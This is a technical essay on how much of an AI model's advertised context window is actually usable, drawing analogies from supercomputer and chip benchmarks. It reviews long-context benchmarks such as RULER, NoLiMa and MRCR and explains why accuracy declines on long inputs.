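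The leading supercomputers score far lower on the HPCG benchmark than on Linpack. In November 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine led both rankings, with 2,198 petaflops on Linpack and 22.00 on HPCG, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Its Linpack score is about 80% of its theoretical peak, while its HPCG score is 0.8% of that peak and 1.0% of its Linpack score. The HPCG scores of the American machines El Capitan and Frontier are also close to 1% of their Linpack scores, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

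To see whether the ratio has been stable, take machines that topped the Linpack ranking, starting with the first HPCG results, in HPCG (2014):

| Linpack leader | List | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | June 2014 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 1.7% |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 93.0 | 0.37 | 0.4% |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |

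From 2014 to 2026, the leading supercomputer's Linpack score rose 65-fold and its HPCG score 38-fold. A forecaster who in 2014 assumed a constant ratio between the two would have overestimated the 2026 HPCG score by a factor of 1.7. That is respectable over twelve years, given that Nagy and colleagues' hindcasts of technology costs were typically off by a factor of 1.5 after ten. The same method applied to TaihuLight in 2016 would have given an estimate too low by a factor of 2.5. The ratio has fluctuated more than it has trended, so Linpack growth predicts HPCG growth roughly over a decade but poorly over two years. For example, TaihuLight raised the Linpack record 2.7-fold, but its HPCG score was 36% lower than that of the machine it displaced.

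The jumps come mostly from design. Machines whose memory and networks are fast relative to their arithmetic have high ratios, such as NEC's vector computers, which reached about 12% in 2016. Japan's K computer ranked first on HPCG in June 2017 but eighth on Linpack (TOP500, 2017). Its successor, Fugaku, had long led HPCG when El Capitan overtook it in June 2025 (TOP500, *HPCG*, 2025). Aurora, an American machine, has more than twice Fugaku's Linpack score but about a third of its HPCG score.

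Software also affects delivered performance. The K computer's HPCG score rose by 41% between 2014 and 2017, from 0.427 to 0.603 petaflops, while its core count and Linpack score stayed the same. Manufacturers and computing centres write their own optimized versions of HPCG, so the gain presumably came from software tuning.

### AI chips: peak speed and training speed

Makers of AI chips quote peak operations per second, a figure that assumes the arithmetic units are always busy. The National Research Council's report on computing performance says a peak rate gives a computer's speed "when it is doing nothing". Training a model also requires moving data between chips and memory, so a training run reaches only part of the peak rate.

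The peak itself depends on numerical precision, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, which suit much of the arithmetic in AI. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) compares ordinary Linpack with a version that allows lower precision. LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast on the lower-precision version and El Capitan 9.2 times as fast, so El Capitan, which trails LineShine by 18% on ordinary Linpack, leads it there by more than two to one. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine built from Nvidia's B200 AI chips, ran 24.4 times as fast. Its speed is about 3,300 petaflops on low-precision Linpack, 135 on ordinary Linpack and 3.8 on HPCG.

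A chip's quoted peak can therefore rise without benefiting the user, because the maker can quote it at a lower precision. Suppose a training run performs 400 trillion operations per second on a chip rated at 1,000 trillion, or 40% of the peak. The maker then starts quoting 2,000 trillion, at half the precision. If the run can't use the lower precision, it still performs 400 trillion, which is now 20% of the quoted peak. If it can, it may speed up enough to stay at 40%.

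A training run at 40% of peak speed can gain at most another factor of 2.5 from better software, because the share of peak can't exceed 100%, although it can fall by more than that factor. Most of any hundredfold gain in training speed therefore has to come from faster chips.

The HPCG results suggest how much such shares vary between chip generations. As a percentage of Linpack, HPCG was 1.8% on Titan, a 2014 entry with Nvidia's K20x chips, and 2.5% on Piz Daint with the P100 in 2017. On the 2026 list it is 1.3% for Leonardo with the A100, 0.8% for Alps with the GH200 and 2.8% for CHIE-4. CHIE-4's percentage is probably high in large part because its ordinary Linpack score is low, since its chips gain so much from lower precision. None of these benchmarks trains a model, so they don't show whether the share achieved in training has been stable, drifted or changed abruptly. But the variation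 is a good reason to measure that share for each generation of chips before using peak speed to forecast training speed.

### Solar power: modules and whole systems

Farmer and Lafond put the price of solar modules at $256 per peak watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and at $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. To get electricity from a module, a household also needs mounting, wiring, electronics and installation labor. Farmer and Lafond note that these other costs had not fallen as fast as module prices in recent years.

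The ratio of module price to system price was therefore gradually falling. A total can't keep falling as fast as its fastest-falling part. In an invented example, a system costs $4 per peak watt, half of it for the module. The module price falls by 10% a year and the price of everything else falls by 3%.

| Year | Module | Everything else | Whole system | Module share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 50% |
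| 10 | $0.70 | $1.47 | $2.17 | 32% |
| 20 | $0.24 | $1.09 | $1.33 | 18% |

After 20 years, the module is 88% cheaper but the whole system is only 67% cheaper. The system price also falls more slowly by then, at about 4.3% a year compared with 6.5% at the start, even though neither part's price trend has changed. Even free modules would cut the remaining system price by only 18%. A forecaster could predict all of this from each part's starting price and trend, but forecasts based only on the module price would become increasingly too optimistic.

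### How far these cases carry over to AI

The closest parallel to the context window is probably clock frequency. Engineers can raise both by design, and companies stop raising them when further increases are no longer worthwhile. Processors kept improving after clock frequency levelled off around 2004, which suggests that the nearly flat window in OpenAI's API doesn't mean usable length will stop improving, though progress might have slowed.

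The parallel fails in one respect, because a chip can do ever more work per clock cycle, but a model can't use more text in one request than its context window holds. Usable length therefore has a ceiling, like the share of peak speed achieved in training, which can't exceed 100%. If the window stays the same size, usable length can grow only until it equals the window. Further progress then requires a larger window or a way around the limit, such as compaction.

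The constant-ratio condition can't be applied directly to most benchmark scores, because they are percentages, and a rise from 45% to 90% doesn't mean that a model can do twice as much work. The libquantum episode applies more directly, because developers can also tune AI systems to a test.

Delivered performance was also easier to track over time in the older technologies than it is in AI. SPEC and HPCG run defined programs and report speed in fixed units, so researchers could calculate the ratio of delivered to rated performance for machines built years apart. Even so, LineShine delivers 80% of its peak on one benchmark and 0.8% on another. A language model's effective context length may likewise be very different for finding a sentence and for summarizing a book, so a forecaster needs a separate ratio for each task, measured on more than one generation of models.

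## Measuring how much of a context window a model can use

To measure a model's effective context length, a tester asks questions whose answers lie in a text, surrounds that text with increasing amounts of other material, and records how often the model answers correctly at each length. The effective length is the longest input at which accuracy still meets a pass mark. The tester's choice of questions, surrounding material or pass mark can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

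### Finding one sentence

The simplest design is the *needle in a haystack* test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one out-of-place sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Kamradt's haystack was a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. In a common version, the needle gives the "special magic number" for some phrase as 12345, and the model has to return the number. Testers usually vary the needle's position and the haystack's length.

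By 2024 this test was *saturated*: the best models scored so high that it no longer separated them. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun et al., 2024) reports nearly perfect scores for models that did badly on its harder tasks. The question repeats the needle's unusual wording and nothing else in the haystack looks like it, so a word processor's search function would do just as well. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model can use a long context, even though by this test alone the effective context length of most models equals their context window. A model that fails is probably useless for long documents.

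### Following links and counting words

RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues built at the chipmaker Nvidia, has 13 tasks. Some are needle tests with several needles, or with a haystack made entirely of needles. Others go beyond retrieval:

- *Multi-hop tracing.* Statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through filler text, and the model has to list every variable that equals 12345.
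- *Aggregation.* The input is a long list of words, and the model has to name the ten most common.
- *Question answering.* The paragraph with the answer to an ordinary reading question sits among unrelated paragraphs.

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. They averaged the 13 task scores and set the pass mark at 85.6%. That was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. The mark is arbitrary, but it is the same for every model. In this table of selected results, K stands for thousand tokens and M for million:

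| Model | Window | Score at 4K | At 32K | At 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | 96.7 | 95.9 | 94.4 | over 128K |
| GLM4 9B | 1M | 94.7 | 89.9 | 83.1 | 64K |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by Gradient | 1M | 95.1 | 85.4 | 72.1 | 16K |
| LWM 7B | 1M | 82.3 | 69.1 | 65.0 | under 4K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 81.2 | 64K |

The first four models each had a window of a million tokens, yet their effective lengths ranged from under 4,000 to over 128,000 tokens. GPT-4 did as well as GLM4, although its window was an eighth the size. All 17 models accepted at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed at that length.

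On one word-counting task with 128,000 tokens of input, Yi-34B, a model with a 200,000-token window, copied over 80% of its output from the worked example in its instructions. It didn't do this on short inputs.

These are 2024 results and shouldn't be read as describing current models. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March 2026 survey, lists only two models above 90% at 128,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Jamba 1.5 Large, both released in 2024. *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Morph, reports that there were no standardized RULER scores for the flagship models of June 2026. Even current scores wouldn't establish how well a model does real work on long documents, because Hsieh and colleagues had no good way to check whether tracing variables and counting words represent that work. They recommend RULER as a convenient check and advise against preferring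 it to more realistic tests.

### Telling similar passages apart

Real documents contain many passages that look like the one the reader wants. A contract, for example, may have six termination clauses. *Multi-round coreference resolution* (MRCR), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, tests whether a model can tell such passages apart. OpenAI released a public version in 2025.

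The input is a long conversation in which a user repeatedly requests short pieces of writing. Several requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the user asks for the second tapir poem, and the model has to reproduce it. The 2-, 4- and 8-needle versions contain that many identical requests. A model that finds all the tapir poems but not their order would pick the right one half the time with two needles and an eighth of the time with eight. OpenAI's version scores the similarity between the reply and the correct text, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model got 60% of the questions right.

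MRCR has no standard pass mark. Testers report an average score for each band of input lengths, the longest being 512,000 to a million tokens. They also need to quote the number of needles. Google has advertised 91.5% at 128,000 tokens for a Gemini model. *Long Context Benchmarks* suspects this score came from an easier version of the test, because Google's technical report gives Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 58% with eight needles. Test settings also affect the score. For GPT-5.2 with eight needles and inputs of around 256,000 tokens, *Long Context Benchmarks* found scores of 77.0%, 70.0% and 63.9% from testers who used different amounts of reasoning and different ways of averaging. The best score at a million tokens was 76% in March 2026, so the test is not yet saturated at full length.

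The similar requests in MRCR are *distractors*, pieces of text that resemble the relevant passage but are not the answer. *Context Rot*, a July 2025 study by Hong, Troynikov and Huber from the company Chroma, measured the effect of distractors separately. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight input lengths and with the needle in 11 positions. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle contained the classmate's advice to write every week, while a distractor contained a college professor's advice to write every day.

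A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects on longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Both responses count as failures in an accuracy score, but a user would much rather be told that the model found no answer.

Hong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that all 18 models did better when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when the text made sense. They don't know why. Chroma makes software that picks out relevant passages for AI models, so it benefits if models handle long inputs badly. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

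### Questions that share no words with the answer

A word search helps with most of these tests, but *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that help. In one item, the needle is the statement that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to recall that the museum is in Helsinki and connect the needle to the question amid thousands of tokens of other text.

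NoLiMa tested 13 models with context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, mostly on inputs of up to 32,000. A model passes at a given length if it keeps at least 85% of its own score on short inputs. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their short-input score. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but it still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and its effective length was 8,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had passed RULER at 128,000 tokens, had an effective length of 2,000 on NoLiMa. The difference in pass marks doesn't explain this, because Gemini kept 98% of its short-input score at 128,000 tokens on RULER and so would have passed there under NoLiMa's rule too.

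*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives a more direct comparison because it reports results for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on both tests at the same input lengths. As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on a RULER question-answering task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa.

Hong and colleagues note that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside facts, such as the location of a museum, so the test may measure general knowledge as well as reading. But missing knowledge would lower the score at every length, and GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs, so it knew the facts. Hong and colleagues also wrote eight needles for each question, with wording that ranged from more to less similar to the question's. The better models could answer with any of the eight on short inputs,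 but their accuracy fell faster with length when the wording was less similar, which supports the idea behind NoLiMa.

There is hardly any public evidence of how current frontier models perform on NoLiMa. In June 2026, the *NoLiMa 64K* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, listed only one model at 64,000 tokens, MiniCPM-SALA, with a self-reported 42.9%. The 2,000-token figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, may therefore be far too low for its successors. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters, or very roughly 250,000 tokens, and requires the model to cite the sentence it relied on, which helps expose lucky guesses.

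### Stories and working documents

In most of the tests so far, the answer lies in one or a few sentences. Fiction.liveBench, from the interactive fiction site Fiction.live, instead uses questions about long stories that no single sentence answers. In an invented example, the model might have to work out which characters know by the last chapter that the captain forged a letter, which requires tracking who was present in each scene. The benchmark reports a score at each length and sets no pass mark. Cleary observes in *Do long context windows actually work?* that accuracy on this test declines long before the input reaches the maximum window.

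HELMET, a 2024 benchmark, was the broadest attempt to test whether performance on artificial tasks predicts performance on practical ones. It covers seven kinds of task at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, including summarizing, answering questions from retrieved passages, and ranking passages by their relevance to a query. Across 59 models, scores on needle tests and similar artificial tasks did not reliably predict performance on practical ones. Most models had perfect needle scores, so those scores could do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

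Correlations between HELMET's categories of practical tasks were also low, so a model that summarizes long reports well may be mediocre at ranking search results. This is a bigger problem for forecasters than the failure of needle tests, because they can't fix it by replacing an artificial test with one realistic task. HELMET suggests question answering over retrieved passages as a quick check, because it predicted the other tasks better than artificial tests did, but still recommends testing a range of tasks.

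LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions on material from 8,000 to 2 million words long. In one type of question, the model gets a grammar and vocabulary of a rare language and must choose the correct translation of a new sentence. Human experts scored 53.7% with 15 minutes per question. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 63.3%, ahead of GPT-4o with 46.0%. Gemini's lead over the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because 15 minutes is too short to read a book-length document.

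Realistic collections like this don't show the effect of length well, because the long documents come with different questions from the short ones. Average scores can also mislead. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's average on the original LongBench mostly reflected its score at whichever length had the most questions. On one set of news articles, that length was under 4,000 tokens.

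Still, models do much better on some realistic tests than their scores on artificial ones would suggest. *Long Context Benchmarks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000 on LongBench Pro, a later collection. Under NoLiMa's 85% rule, its effective length on LongBench Pro would be at least 256,000 tokens. The same model scored at most 58% on eight-needle MRCR with half as much text.

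AA-LCR, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, avoids the problem of mixed lengths by using only one. It has 100 questions, each about a set of documents totaling around 100,000 tokens, such as company reports or legal texts. A question of this kind might require finding a sales figure in one report and a correction to it in another, then working out the growth rate. Testing at a single length can't produce a curve of scores against length, and so can't give an effective length, but it compares models on a realistic amount of reading.

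Hong and colleagues measured the effect of input length on a realistic task. They took 306 questions about a user's past chats from the LongMemEval benchmark and asked each one twice, first giving the model the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and then only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the model families did clearly better on the short version, even with extended reasoning on. In one case, the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the full history didn't contain the dates, although it did.

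### How a model can fail at 1,000 tokens

*Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) reports the most extreme figures, from tests of 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Paulsen defines the *maximum effective context window* as the largest number of tokens a model can take, for a given type of problem, before performance measurably degrades. Some leading models failed with as few as 100 tokens of input, and most had become much less accurate by 1,000. Paulsen reports effective windows more than 99% smaller than advertised.

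These numbers make more sense once one sees the task. The input is a list of invented facts, such as that Abigail Holmes has 19 red balloons. Paulsen used four types of question:

1. How many objects does a named person have?
2. How many objects are there of one color or kind?
3. How many objects are there in total?
4. Who has objects of a given color or kind, sorted by name, with their numbers joined into one long string?

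Only the first is a needle test. The others require arithmetic or sorting over many rows, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Each row takes about ten tokens, so 1,000 tokens hold about 100 rows. Suppose a model handles each row correctly 99% of the time, however long the list is. It then gets the grand total right about 90% of the time with 10 rows, 37% with 100 rows and 13% with 200. Its accuracy falls this far within 2,000 tokens because there are more rows to add, even though it handles each row as reliably as before.

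The threshold also pushes the figures down, because any measurable decline counts and more trials make smaller declines measurable. A drop from 99% to 97% could easily be chance with 100 trials at each length, but not with 10,000. The same model would therefore have a shorter effective window if the tester ran more trials. Paulsen also grouped results into steps of 5,000 tokens for the needle question but 100 tokens for the other three, so only those three could show a failure at 100 tokens. A 99% shortfall is also easy to reach when the window is huge, since a model that works perfectly up to 10,000 tokens falls 99% short of a million.

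Paulsen's figures are a good reason not to paste a long table into a chat and ask for a total, but they are not a general limit on how much a model can read. Paulsen also points out that results depend on the task. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, was among the best models at adding up selected items and among the worst at finding a single one.

Models can also lose accuracy on ordinary reading questions when the input is short. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) gave GPT-4.1, which has a window of more than a million tokens, two sets of 200 questions and padded the input from 256 to 2,048 tokens with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions answerable from one passage, and from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that normally require facts from several documents. Under the 85% rule, GPT-4.1 passes at 2,048 tokens on the single-passage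 set but fails at 512 on the multi-document set. The multi-document result may be too pessimistic, because Dhara and Sheth kept only a 256-token excerpt around each answer, which could have cut out some of the facts the model needed.

### One curve, several effective lengths

The pass mark can matter a lot even when the task and the model stay the same. Here are the full RULER results for Gradient's extended version of Llama 3 70B:

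| Input length | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 95.1 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 85.4 | 80.9 | 72.1 |

To find the effective length, go along the row to the last score that meets the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Score needed | Effective length |
|---|---|---|
| RULER's mark | 85.6 | 16K |
| 85% | 85.0 | 32K |
| 80% | 80.0 | 64K |
| 85% of the score at 4K | 80.8 | 64K |
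| Half the score at 4K | 47.6 | at least 128K |

The model's usable context is 32,000 tokens with an 85% threshold, 64,000 with an 80% threshold, and at least 128,000, the longest input tested, if the threshold is half its short-input score. All three figures are legitimate descriptions of the same measurements. An 85% threshold can also mean either 85% of the questions or 85% of the model's own short-input score, and the first is stricter here.

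Lowering RULER's mark by 0.6 points, to 85%, doubles the model's effective length, but this difference is mostly an artifact. Each tested length is double the one before, and the model's score at 32,000 tokens happens to fall between the two marks. Each score comes from 6,500 examples and has a standard error of up to about 0.4 points, so a rerun could easily move the score across either mark.

It helps to estimate where the curve crosses the mark, assuming that the score falls in a straight line between neighboring lengths, with each doubling as an equal step. This curve then crosses 85.6% at about 31,000 tokens, 85% at 34,000 and 80% at 69,000. The first two lengths are now close together, as they should be for marks only 0.6 points apart. The gap between 34,000 and 69,000 remains because this model loses accuracy slowly, so a five-point difference in the mark covers a whole doubling of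 length. A model whose accuracy fell steeply would have similar lengths at 85% and 80%. Epoch AI's L80, the estimated input length at which accuracy falls to 80%, is a crossing point of this kind.

*Needle Threading* (2024) calculates a separate effective length for each task. For a single needle, it uses the worst position in the text, which suits a user who can't know where the relevant passage will be. Hsieh and colleagues also ranked models without a pass mark, using a weighted average of scores over all lengths. GLM4 came third when long inputs had more weight and sixth when short inputs did.

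The share of its advertised context window that a model can use depends on the score required. On the same data, Gradient's Llama can use 1.6% of its window under RULER's threshold and at least 12.8% under the half-score rule. No fixed share can therefore be right in general, including the 60% to 70% that *Long Context Benchmarks* repeats as a rule of thumb.

### Separating long-input loss from weak baseline ability

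A model can answer a question about a long document incorrectly because of the document's length, or because it would have got the question wrong anyway. LWM 7B scores below RULER's fixed threshold at 4,000 tokens, so its effective length is under 4,000. But its scores decline slowly as the input gets longer, and under NoLiMa's relative threshold its effective length on the same data is 16,000 tokens.

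Yang and colleagues built 100-LongBench to separate the two effects. It has eight tasks in four groups: retrieving keys, finding passages, answering questions and summarizing. The tester can set the input to any length by mixing the relevant article with others of the same kind. For the question-answering tasks, they removed items that a model could answer without seeing the text, since those test its memory. They then define *base ability*, B, as the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. If S(l) is the score at a longer length l, then

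LongScore(l) = (S(l) − B) / B

A LongScore of −30% means that the model has lost 30% of its short-input score. Averaged over lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the results were:

| Model | Base ability | Average long-input score | LongScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.1 | 40.7 | −31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 39.8 | −30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 36.3 | −17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 | 20.4 | −28.8% |

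Qwen2.5 14B has the highest score on long inputs, but its score drops by the largest share from short inputs to long ones. Llama 3.1 8B drops much less but still scores lower on long inputs because it had a lower score on short ones. Part of Qwen's drop may come from the setup, since Yang and colleagues used an add-on method to extend its listed window from 32,000 tokens to 128,000.

Separating base ability from the share retained on long inputs is useful for studying progress over time. A long-input score is the product of the two, just as delivered performance was rated performance multiplied by a ratio. Suppose a model's successor raises the long-input score from 40 to 60. If base ability went from 50 to 75, both models keep 80% of it, and the successor is only better at the task. If base ability went from 50 to 60, the successor no longer loses anything on long inputs. The long-input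 scores are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who wants to know whether models are learning to use their windows also needs to know base ability.

LongScore can also mislead. A model that gets 5% right at every length has a perfect LongScore of zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, so a model that drops from 60% to 30% keeps half its score but only a seventh of its advantage over guessing. On such tests, it would be better to subtract the guessing score before calculating the share retained.

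### Which measure suits which use

Someone who needs a model for a particular job should test it on that job, with an absolute pass mark. A law firm that can tolerate one error in twenty needs 95% accuracy on its own contracts at their usual length, whether the errors come from the length or from weak legal reasoning. The firm can easily copy the approach Hong and colleagues took with LongMemEval by asking each question twice, once with the full file and once with only the relevant pages. If the model does well on the pages but badly on the file, sending less text would help. If it does badly on both, a longer window won't help.

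Buyers who have to rely on published scores will learn most from the test that is hard in the same way as their own task. Eight-needle MRCR is a reasonable guide for long chat histories or files full of near-duplicates. NoLiMa is closer to searching a document without knowing its vocabulary, though buyers would need scores for current models. AA-LCR and LongBench v2 are better guides for questions that draw on whole reports. Engineers comparing ways to extend a window will find a relative measure such as LongScore more useful than an absolute one, because it corrects for how good the starting model was.

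Forecasters need a test with scores for several generations of models. It must also include lengths at which the best models still fail, or the effective length will be the longest input tested, as it was for Gemini 1.5 Pro on RULER. RULER and NoLiMa have clear rules for calculating an effective length from scores at different input lengths, but they have few scores for recent models. MRCR has recent scores up to a million tokens but no agreed pass mark, so a forecaster has to set one in advance.

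## Why usable length falls short of the window

Accuracy can fall on long inputs for several reasons, and forecasts depend on which one applies. If developers have trained models too little on long text, more training should close the gap between the context window and the usable length. If the cause is how models compute, the gap should return at some greater length.

### Attention and dilution

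Nearly all large language models take in earlier text through a mechanism called *attention*. To process a token, the model computes a relevance score for each earlier token. It then raises e to each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, a step called *softmax*. This produces weights that are all above zero and sum to one. The model uses them to take a weighted average of the information it has stored for the earlier tokens. Many units called *attention heads* do this in parallel.

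Because the weights sum to one, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores g higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n)

With a lead of g = 10, the weight falls from 0.69 among 10,000 irrelevant tokens to 0.18 among 100,000 and 0.02 among a million, a decline called *attention dilution*. Keeping the weight at 0.69 among a million tokens takes a lead of 14.6, because a hundredfold increase in n requires an extra ln 100 ≈ 4.6. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the input length to guarantee a fixed weight in the worst case.

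The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the context length. The relevant token keeps at least half the weight until n reaches e^g, so each extra unit of lead multiplies that length by about 2.7. Raising g from 10 to 12 raises this limit from about 22,000 tokens to 163,000. In this idealized case, a modest improvement in telling relevant from irrelevant text greatly increases usable length.

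Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution inside a small model they had trained to pick the document that answers a query. With 500 documents in the input, the relevant one supplied 91% of the output of a key attention layer. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it supplied 1%. Under the formula, if the lead stayed constant, 20 times as many documents should cut the relevant document's contribution, relative to all the others, by a factor of about 20, but it fell by a factor of about 350. The relevant document's own score had also dropped, perhaps because the model had trained on only 256 documents at a time.

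They then tried two remedies. One multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, so that the lead grows as the formula requires. The other uses the model's own attention scores to make a shortlist of 256 documents partway through. The table gives the percentage of queries answered with the right document, on web searches and on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia:

| Method | Web, 500 documents | Web, 10,000 | HotpotQA, 500 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
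|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8 | 0.2 | 97.0 | 0.5 |
| Scores scaled by log | 95.5 | 16.5 | 96.5 | 56.8 |
| Shortlist | 96.0 | 18.8 | 98.2 | 78.5 |
| Conventional search | 95.5 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 79.5 |

The last row is the most informative because conventional search scores each document separately and so has no dilution, yet it also fell to 20.2% on web queries. Most of that decline must come from the many near-miss documents that Gollapudi and colleagues deliberately included. On HotpotQA, dilution explains most of the loss. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the web queries, but this is weak evidence that dilution was the problem because conventional search scored nearly as low.

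### Distances that are rare in training

A model also has to learn to relate tokens that are far apart, and training gives it few examples. A text of L tokens contains L − i pairs at distance i, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair at the maximum distance. Short documents make the imbalance worse. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted distances in a widely used training set cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Distances in the upper half of the range made up less than 20% of all pairs, and those in the top quarter less than 5%.

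Researchers trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one with a window of 2,000 tokens and one with 4,000, and tested them throughout training on finding hidden six-digit numbers. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both reached 1,280 tokens after that distance between tokens had occurred about 100 billion times in their training data. How often a distance occurred in training seems to have mattered more than the size of the window.

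An and colleagues also found a fix, called STRING, that needs no retraining. This adds to the evidence from two small models on an easy task, which wouldn't settle the question alone. STRING replaces the rare long distances between tokens with shorter, more common ones. In a nine-token example, the distances from the last token are normally 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. STRING drops the three largest and reuses small ones, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0. It then adds a small constant to the distances in the farther part of the text so that the nearest tokens still count as nearest.

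On RULER with 128,000 tokens, STRING raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66.6 to 81.7 and Qwen2 72B's from 53.7 to 84.6. Both models' effective lengths rose from 64,000 to 100,000 tokens. The input length didn't change, so length alone can't have caused the errors that STRING removed. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gained only three points, and its effective length stayed at 32,000 tokens.

### Windows stretched after training

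Training on long text takes a lot of compute, because attention compares every pair of tokens and the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. Developers therefore often train mostly on shorter text and enlarge the window afterwards.

The usual way to extend a window is to adjust the *position encoding*, the part of the model that represents where tokens are. Most open models use rotary encoding, which turns the numbers representing a token through angles that increase with its position. Beyond the trained length, some angles are new to the model. The simplest remedy is to divide every position by a constant. Stretching a window from 8,192 tokens to 1,048,576 means dividing by 128, which puts neighbouring tokens 1/128 of a step apart. Other methods change the rotation speeds by raising a setting called the base frequency. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026)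 describes a trade-off in this setting between performance inside the trained range and beyond it.

Either way, the model immediately accepts longer input, which is enough to raise the headline figure. Gradient's Llama 3 is an extreme case. Gradient enlarged its window from about 8,000 tokens to a million, but the model passed RULER only up to 16,000 tokens.

Stretching can also damage some abilities more than others. An and colleagues applied YaRN, a popular stretching method, to Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens. The model's score on RULER's needle tasks rose from 92.6 to 94.7, so those tasks alone would not have revealed that its score for tracing linked variables fell from 70.4 to 39.8.

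### Competition from similar passages

The dilution formula treats all irrelevant tokens alike, but on-topic text scores much closer to the answer than random text does. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B, using the attention heads that do most of the retrieving. The relevant passage scored about 7 to 10 higher than repeated filler sentences, but only 2 to 3 higher than on-topic Wikipedia passages without the answer. Those on-topic passages outscored the filler by 5.83 on average, and since e^5.83 is about 340, each on-topic token drew as much attention as 340 filler tokens.

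As expected, a few such distractors caused most of the loss in accuracy. Gao and colleagues kept inputs at 128,000 tokens and raised the share of on-topic distractors from zero to 100%. In one case, 58% of Qwen2.5 7B's total accuracy loss had occurred by the time the share reached 10%. Removing half the distractors from a search result may therefore help very little.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the relevant token's attention score is 14 higher than each neutral token's and 2 higher than each rival's. Among 32,000 neutral tokens, it gets a weight of 0.97, so length alone has little effect. Adding ten rivals cuts the weight to 0.42. That is a larger drop than a million neutral tokens would cause without rivals, although length would then matter too, since the weight would be 0.55.

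*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar contrast in five open models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. With neutral text around the statement, Qwen2.5 1.5B stayed between 96% and 100% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When other statements about secret codes filled the same space, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

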